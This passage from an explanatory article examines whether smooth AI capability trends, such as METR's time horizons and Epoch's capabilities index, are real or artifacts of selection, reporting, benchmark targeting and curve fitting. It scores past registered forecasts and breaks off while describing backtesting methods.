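# Testing whether smooth trends in AI capability are real: forecasts, fresh tasks, independent suites and simulations

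## What it would mean for a smooth AI trend to be an artifact

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because models soon go from failing nearly every task to solving nearly every task. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from the next. To track AI over longer periods, researchers have built measures that cover many levels of difficulty and plotted each model's result against its release date. Results at the frontier, meaning the best that any model has achieved by a given date, tend to fall near a smooth rising line. People now use such lines to forecast, plan investments and argue about policy.

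A smooth AI trend is an artifact if selection, reporting, optimization or curve fitting produced it without a matching regularity in capability. Suspecting this is reasonable on its face, because people decide which models to test, which tasks to include, which results to publish and which curve to draw. Whether those decisions produce the trend is an empirical question, and the answer can differ for different claims about the trend.

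### Two trend lines

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, drew the better known of the two. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks about eight times each, and examined how the models' success fell off as tasks took humans longer. Their 170 tasks ran from picking out a shell script in a list of four files (three seconds) to projects of around 30 hours. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

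logit p = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's probability of success, logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and t is the time a human needs for the task, in minutes. A more able model has a higher a, and b sets how fast success drops with each doubling of task length. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives a stated probability of success, usually 50%. At 50% the logit is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

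GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a/b = 2. If b is 0.6, a value picked for illustration, then a is 1.2. The curve then gives GPT-4 a 77% chance of success on a one-minute task, 50% on a four-minute task and 23% on a sixteen-minute task. Its 80% horizon is about 50 seconds, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours; the AI usually works several times faster. The chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds at about a third of tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

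Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and estimated that the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's doubling times on that suite as 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023. METR's most recent measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

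The other line comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results. A latent capability score is a number estimated for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method on a different scale. Their formula is

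score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty, both on one scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α describes the spread of difficulty within the benchmark. When α is high, scores rise from near zero to near the top over a small gain in capability. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, Ho and colleagues fixed both with WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense language understanding, by setting its D to 0 and its α to 1. GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60 then corresponds to 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5's 2.65 to 93%. On this scale the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

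Neither formula uses release dates. Researchers add those only when they plot each model's estimated horizon or score, so the estimation step doesn't obviously force the points onto a smooth trend.

### Three claims that share one chart

A reader can conclude from either chart that capability is rising, that it rises at a constant rate, and that the same rate will hold on other tasks. Popular discussion often treats these three claims as one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that share the chart and imply that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires all three claims, and probably others about jobs.

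That capability is rising is the most modest claim. It requires only that the measure put models in roughly the right order.

Showing that AI capability improves at a constant rate requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found an example of the problem in METR's data. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve, which came out almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Across that range, tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten and look identical on the chart. This doesn't cast doubt on whether a model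 with a five-hour horizon is more capable than one with a three-minute horizon.

The claim that the horizon doubles every so many days is about minutes, so it is true or false whatever capability may be. Lewis's objection therefore leaves the trend meaningful, but it means we can't assume that equal steps on the chart are equal gains in ability. For practical purposes, then, a trend is real if the regularity persists when someone changes the models, the tasks, the reporting, the models' exposure to the test, and the curve.

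Even on its own scale, neither line shows a constant rate. METR's doubling time is a third shorter since 2023 than over the whole span. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. These figures are compatible with steady growth within each period, but one fixed rate since 2019 is hard to defend.

The claim about other tasks can be false even if the other two are true. In a note published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software tasks. Horizons at different levels can still grow at the same rate, and METR reports similar exponential trends in several domains with very different horizons. There is less evidence about the rate. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming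 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolated horizons at 80% success are 33 times those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. These ratios also compare levels, and the extrapolated horizons were converted from Epoch scores into METR horizons rather than measured directly. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which is evidence about the rate but covers only four months.

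A trend line's height can also be wrong while its slope is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. So the claim that Claude has a twelve-hour horizon may be badly off even if horizons do double in well under a year.

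### How a line can be manufactured

The choice of models can create an upward trend by itself. A frontier chart includes only models that set a new record, so its scores can only rise. If thirty equally able models took a noisy test one after another, the best score so far would still tend to rise. If the records came from this kind of luck, the record-holders should score lower on average when retested, whereas models that are truly better should hold their scores. A chart may also leave out capable models. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

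*Choice of tasks.* The METR author's note says that benchmark designers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Extending a suite this way could space out the models' successes by design. If it does, the measured rate of progress should change when other people pick the tasks, whereas steady general progress should give a similar rate on any sensible selection. When METR enlarged its own suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026), and METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. *METR Time Horizons* raises the broader worry that the fast recent trend may reflect METR's focus on coding, where AI companies concentrate their efforts.

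A trend could look smooth because of *selective reporting*, if developers publish their flattering results and withhold the rest. The unpublished results should then be worse than the published ones, or at least more erratic, and including them would change the trend's shape or make it noisier. If the steady progress is real, there is no reason to expect such a difference. METR says it publishes every estimate for a public model once it has one it can stand behind. This guards against deliberately hiding low scores, but less well against checking surprising results for longer than expected ones.

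*Training towards the test.* Companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and most benchmark tasks are of this kind. Scores may therefore rise because models have practised similar tasks. If so, models should do better on familiar tasks than on fresh ones, meaning tasks kept from the developers, or written or released after the models were built. If practice drives the trend, this gap should widen over time.

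A gap between a model's results on public and private tasks does not prove that it trained on the public ones. When METR (2026) recalculated time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' horizons moved by 5–10%. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning optimization problems, a type of work at which this model does well elsewhere. METR's researcher suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move one model's estimate.

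METR fits curves twice, first to turn a model's successes into a horizon and then to draw a trend through the horizons. The first fit can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks under 15 minutes, and when METR altered the data so that it passed them all, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the logistic curve could drop more steeply. However, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and an exponential decay to AI results on a collection of mathematical programming problems, and got closely matching rankings of the models, with horizons of the same order of magnitude.

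At the second stage, the dispute is over the shape of the trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, a curve that rises and then levels off, to METR's horizons for fifteen frontier models. On this fit, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it by minimising that error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They also say the two are not directly comparable.

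Later results don't fit this sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here mid-2025, when the frontier was around two hours, so the implied ceiling is about four. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon well above four hours even without the public tasks. Ge and colleagues were still right about the method. The same fifteen points fit both an exponential and a plateau, so a regularity that depends on which one is chosen comes from the curve. A regularity in the data should appear under any reasonable curve and continue into points not used in the fitting.

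### Severe tests, and why a correct forecast may prove little

A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, building on Karl Popper, made this idea central to her account of scientific evidence, in which agreement between a claim and the data supports the claim only if that agreement would have been unlikely were the claim false.

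Suppose a trend has an 80% chance of passing a test if progress is real and steady, and the same chance if the trend is an artifact. Passing then wouldn't help us tell which is true. If an artifact had only a 20% chance of passing, a pass would multiply the odds in favour of real progress by four, so someone who began at even odds should become 80% confident that progress is real.

This matters most for forecasts, because they feel like the hardest test. Suppose a school's pupils get no better at mathematics from one year to the next, but the school adds another week of practice on past papers every year, and the average exam mark rises by two points a year. Anyone could extend the line and correctly predict next year's mark for as long as the school keeps adding weeks, even though the pupils' mathematics isn't improving. An unfamiliar kind of exam would reveal this.

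AI trends are open to the same problem. If companies devote a little more training to benchmark-like tasks with each generation of models, or if benchmark designers keep setting new tasks the same distance beyond what current models can do, the next point will land on the trend line whether or not general capability has kept pace. A correct forecast therefore doesn't show that a trend is real, because an artifact is also predictable while its cause persists. A trend is more likely to be a mixture than purely real or purely an artifact. Part of the slope may come from general ability and part from practice on similar tasks, and forecasting the total doesn't show how much comes from each.

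Forecasting exposes artifacts that have no lasting cause. If someone chose a curve from many because it happened to fit the old points, there is no reason to expect it to fit new ones. But a failed forecast doesn't show that the earlier trend was an artifact, because a real rate can change, as the rates measured by METR and Epoch both seem to have done around 2024.

So each kind of test is severe against some artifacts and feeble against others:

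| Test | Artifacts it can expose | What can slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered forecast: someone records a prediction, and the rule for deciding the outcome, before the result exists | A fitted curve that suits only past points | Any artifact with a lasting cause, such as steady training towards the test |
| Backtest: an analyst later computes a forecast from data up to an earlier date, then compares it with what followed | A fitted curve that breaks down outside its own data | Lasting causes again, and hindsight in choosing the method or the cut-off date |
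| Fresh tasks: models attempt tasks that are newer than they are, or that their developers have never seen | Training towards the test | A slanted choice of tasks, if the new ones copy the old design |
| Independent suites: different people build tasks from different material and score them separately | Choice of tasks; training towards one particular test | Pressures that all the suites share, such as a preference for work a program can grade |
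| Null simulation: researchers simulate a world without the claimed regularity and put it through the same selection and analysis as the real data | Choice of models, selective reporting, the fitted curve | Any mechanism that the simulation leaves out |

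## Scoring forecasts registered before the results

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks over the following years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022. The best model reached about 50%. Because the forecasters had recorded a number and a date in advance, it was clear afterwards that the result had surprised them.

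Registered forecasts are an obvious first check on a smooth trend, but much of the work comes before anyone forecasts anything.

### Fixing the question

A benchmark score depends on the version of the tasks, the software around the model and who does the marking. Organisers have to settle all of this beforehand, or the result will be ambiguous enough for anyone to claim that their forecast was right.

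AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 that is a good example. One question concerned RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The prediction market Manifold hosted a copy of the question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, which sets out the rules. Any AI system counts if it operates within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the humans who attempted the same problems. It may use tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model act step by step). The question resolves to the score AI Digest reports, and a score exactly on the boundary between two answer ranges goes to the higher range.

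Someone also has to rule on cases that the wording doesn't cover. For this survey, that person was Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland also chose the scoring method and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Each forecaster then gave a median, the value they thought the outcome was as likely to be above as below, and could add an 80% interval. The group forecast is the median of those medians.

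### Proper scoring rules and skill

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best-known one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

B = (q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

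To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. Their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when q = p. The absolute difference |q − y| is not a proper rule. Someone who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so they would expect to score best by claiming certainty.

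For a quantity such as a benchmark score, organisers can treat a forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold the result might pass, and add up their Brier scores. The total is called the continuous ranked probability score. When the forecast is a single number, this score equals the absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome. Forecasters minimise that error on average by reporting their median, so absolute error is a fair way to score median forecasts.

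Proper scoring rules can also be used to evaluate statistical models. Nguyen and Fithian used several to compare ways of estimating time horizons. Their flexible curve predicted AI success on held-out data better than METR's straight-line relation.

An error of ten points might be excellent or terrible, depending on how hard the question was. A skill score compares it with the error of some naive forecast:

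skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one is negative.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI analysed their answers and describes the group as fairly junior, with high expectations of AI. Of the forecasters, 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose reported scores were far above the previous best on two of the five benchmarks.

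| Benchmark | Best score when forecast (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software problems) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
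| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

RE-Bench scores are scaled so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert, so they can't be averaged with the others. The mean error on the four percentage benchmarks was 10.1 points. Repeating the best scores known after o3 would have given a mean error of 30.3 points. The skill is therefore 1 − 10.1/30.3, or 0.67.

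That skill score is respectable, but the baseline is weak, because hardly anyone following AI in early 2025 expected benchmark scores to stay flat. A slightly less naive rule is that models close half the remaining gap to 100% in a year. It would have predicted 86% on SWE-bench Verified, 68% on Cybench, 62% on OSWorld and 62% on FrontierMath, for a mean error of 12.8 points. Against this rule, the forecasters' skill drops to 0.21. The rule beats their median on three of the four benchmarks and loses overall only because it is badly wrong on FrontierMath. Choosing "half" with hindsight is a little unfair, but a third or two-thirds would have given similar mean errors of 14.3 and 12.4 points. So most of what the forecasters got right was that scores would rise a lot.

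The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast is also less impressive than it looks, because the pooled median fell between two groups that missed in opposite directions. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 forecast before o3 and 275 after. Epoch AI puts the earlier group's median about 30% below the outcome and the later group's about 10% above it.

The forecasters' 80% intervals were well calibrated overall. If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, about 80% of these intervals should contain the outcome over many questions. The share was 87% for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%.

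Forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. AI Digest asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. The median answers for three of them were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised its rating in all three, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their mean is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

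The revenue miss has some bearing on whether the benchmark trend is an artifact. If companies had only been training models to pass tests, we might have expected scores to rise as forecast and paying customers to lag behind. Instead, customers arrived faster than forecast. But revenue can grow for many reasons besides capability, including falling prices and better sales teams.

### What the deciding source can change

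Manifold's copy of the RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 was Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of them. Its seven-task average would have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on the other two, or 1.38 if it had averaged 2 on them. The forecast of 1.1 therefore looks exact only when compared with the five-task average. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

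The OSWorld result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. This doubled the forecasters' error there, from 6.3 points to 12.6, but lowered their overall skill only from 0.70 to 0.67, because the error of a "no change" forecast grew too. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data, so the scores at the start and end of the year don't quite measure the same thing.

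The 24% starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the 40.7% outcome came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower numbers. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%, so the year's true gain was probably nearer 22 points than 17. AI Digest could not resolve one question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025.

These problems limit the precision of the survey's main result but do not overturn it. An error of 0.03 on RE-Bench or 0.7 on FrontierMath is much smaller than the uncertainty in the outcome, so neither is evidence of extraordinary foresight.

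### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who finished third in the 2025 survey, published a new set of predictions on 14 January 2026. At the time, METR's longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had meanwhile estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take it literally. Cotra was persuaded more by the model's results on the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which it had solved at least once. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible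 that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

METR's staff had been about as cautious as Cotra was in January. In late 2025, when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, one of them informally asked colleagues to forecast the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. These averages imply a median a little above 20 hours. The questions were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable figure, and respondents saw only about a 60% chance of getting a clear answer.

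They were right to worry about measurement. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand and gives no success rate, and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

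If a work week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the frontier has passed Cotra's January median and reached the 80th percentile. It has also passed both thresholds that METR's staff considered. The March guess of 100 hours would then be further off than the January forecast, which was 0.7 doublings too low, because it is 1.3 doublings too high with under four weeks left. People seem to have overreacted to Opus 4.6 much as they did to o3.

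The "yes" on the 32-hour question may depend on the choice of curve. METR reported in March that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% cut would reduce the 40-hour estimate to 26 hours. The 16-hour question would still resolve "yes", but the 32-hour question would resolve "no", and the METR staff's mean Brier score would improve from 0.30, which is worse than guessing 50% every time, to 0.09.

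AI Digest and the AI Futures Project's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, asks for the doubling time that best fits METR's frontier models on 31 December. Four days after the survey closed, METR replaced its task suite. The organisers had allowed for this. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a clear successor suite counts if its tasks are of comparable difficulty at the same length. Whether November's tasks qualify is a matter of judgement, because METR deliberately added open-ended work that a program can't grade. Traders on that market had put 17% or 18% on each of four ranges, which run from under three months to four and a half months. The reported 3.6 months falls within one of these ranges, but it may not come from the fit that the question prescribes.

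### Todd's scoring of 18 months

The broadest recent attempt to score AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared predictions from about 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

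Todd made formal forecasts in August 2025 on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models scored 53% a year earlier. For three other forecasts, the results fell within Todd's stated ranges or were heading there.

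The panel did no better when forecasting over a shorter period. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd counts the three-hour mark as reached in April.

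The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, Todd's Brier score on that question will be 0.93², or 0.86.

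Todd offers two explanations for the slow forecasts. The first is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued. The second is the mistake of thinking in percentage points. Todd considers going from 2% to 4% as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. In the logistic formula behind Epoch's index, these two steps are roughly equal, requiring rises of 0.71 and 0.81 in α(C − D), whereas going from 10% to 12% requires a rise of only 0.20. Someone who expects the same number of points each year will therefore predict far too little progress in the middle of the curve and too much near the top.

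The main forecasts for the end of 2026 stand as follows in early December. A record can only rise, so a forecast that models have already exceeded is effectively settled, even if its date hasn't arrived.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Latest reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: longest 50% horizon | 24 hours | About a work week | Formally open; probably too low |
| METR staff: 50% horizon above 16 hours | 68% | About a work week | Formally open; probably yes |
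| METR staff: 50% horizon above 32 hours | 29% | About a work week | Open; may depend on the curve |
| Cotra: Epoch Capabilities Index | 169, implying about 85% on FrontierMath | 94% on FrontierMath | Open |
| Cotra: revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion in July | Open; probably too low |
| AI Digest 2026: METR doubling time | Market spread from under 3 to over 7 months | About 3.6 months | Open |
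| Forecasting Research Institute panel: longest 80% horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours reached in April | Formally open; probably too low |
| Todd: FrontierMath | 32% | 94% in September | Missed |

### What hits and misses reveal

One group forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and was almost exactly right. Months later, most members of a different panel forecast below 32% for the end of 2026 and were far off. Both groups were forecasting the same benchmark, so whether its trend is real can't explain the difference in their accuracy. That difference has more to do with who was asked and how much each group trusted the latest results.

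An accurate forecast may not favour one view of AI over another. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected them later had a mean of 0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The gap is well within chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI notes that people with long timelines may expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores mean less. Forecasting the scores doesn't settle that disagreement, which is close to the dispute over whether the trend is an artifact.

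The misses of 2026 are more informative about the trend because nearly all of them underestimated progress. They count against a constant rate, or at least against the slower rates that most people had extended, and against an imminent flattening. They don't cast doubt on whether measured capability is rising.

A long list of missed forecasts can amount to only a few independent tests if the errors are correlated. Cotra, METR's staff and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were all forecasting the same METR chart, and two or three strong models surprised them all. Separate benchmarks overlap too. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with those on the other three benchmarks in the 2025 survey, perhaps because one underlying ability drives all five. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information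 as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, five questions with an illustrative correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

The score also depends on how the predictions are grouped. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the scenario by dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. Averaging by category put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

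Many forecasts are also barely independent of the trend they are supposed to test. For example, Cotra forecast that an index would reach 169. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending the trend by a year gives 169.5. This method is often hard to beat, but if a hundred people extend the same trend, their forecasts count as only one. A formula could produce the same forecast, as the backtests in the next section do.

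Forecasters have to judge which part of the trend to extend. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, METR's doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 gives a horizon of about 20 hours at the end of 2026. The doubling time of 131 days since 2023 gives 40 hours, and the 89 days since 2024 gives 110 hours. All three are straight extrapolations of METR's data, so whichever turns out closest, someone will be able to say that the trend held.

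Forecasters also revise their forecasts to fit the recent trend. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 and 4, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend. This is sensible, but it means that their next forecast will probably look accurate whether the trend reflects general ability or practice on similar tasks.

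### When developers aim for the line

A published trend can influence the results it is used to predict. Managers who see where the trend puts the next point may make it the goal for their next model, assign people to reach it and hold back the release until they do. Chipmakers did something similar for decades with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They planned around it, which helped keep it true.

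However, a self-fulfilling trend is an artifact only if aiming for it raises the score by more than it raises the ability. That can hardly happen with transistor counts, since the transistors counted were real, but it can happen with benchmarks.

AI developers aim at particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Several forecasters in the 2025 survey gave this as a reason to expect fast progress, and those with high forecasts for RE-Bench tended to argue the same way. They were predicting how hard companies would try to raise scores as well as how able the models would become. If such a forecast proves accurate, that is no evidence against training towards the test, because the forecasters expected companies to do it.

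The results don't fit a simple explanation in which developers steer the scores, though. Of the five benchmarks, only SWE-bench Verified had a median forecast that was too high. Forecasts were furthest below the outcome on Cybench, where many forecasters had expected companies to avoid publicising high scores for fear of scrutiny. If targeting were the main cause of the errors, they should have gone the other way. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, however, and SWE-bench Verified scores had less room to rise, because all the models that Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of its problems, just under the median forecast of 88%.

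Forecasts would be a harder test if people registered them in pairs, one for a benchmark that companies advertise and one for work that those companies have little reason to practise. If companies are steering progress towards the benchmark, its scores should stay on trend while performance on the other work falls behind. Epoch AI's own work could serve for the second forecast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from that work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A dated forecast of when a model will meet that standard would be a harder test than another forecast of the index.

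## Extrapolating from data cut off at an earlier date

Registered forecasts take months or years to resolve. A backtest gives an answer straight away, because the later results are already in.

### The procedure

1. Choose a cutoff date and set aside every later result.
2. Fit the trend to the results that remain.
3. Extend the trend and give a prediction interval, a range that should contain a new model's result with a stated probability, usually 95%.
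4. Count how many later models fall inside their intervals, and see whether the misses lean one way.
5. Move the cutoff forward, fit again and repeat.

For a straight line fitted to n models, the prediction interval at a date x₀ is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

With time horizons, x is the release date and y the logarithm of the horizon. ŷ is the line's value at x₀, s is the typical scatter of models around the line, x̄ is the mean release date, and t is a multiplier a little above 2. Under the root, the 1 allows for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for error in the line's height, and the last term for error in the slope, which matters more for forecasts further ahead. Suppose ten models were released at even intervals over two years, and s is half a doubling. The 95% interval extends a factor of 2.6 either side of the line one month after the last release, and a factor of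 3.2 after 13 months.

That modest widening assumes that the line stays straight. The formula doesn't account for changes in the rate, which can make errors far larger at long range than at short range. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of prediction, in which older models serve as references and judges for newer ones. On science tasks, the error in predictions for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with models from early 2025 and 10.39 with models from 2023. Errors also grew with distance when predicting backwards in time.

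### What hindsight lets in

Unlike someone who registers a forecast in advance, anyone who runs a backtest already knows the outcome. They can try several cutoffs, formulas (an exponential, say, or the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues preferred) and sets of models, then report the ones that work. This can happen without dishonesty, because an analyst who knows that progress sped up in 2024 will naturally choose a method that can fit the speed-up.

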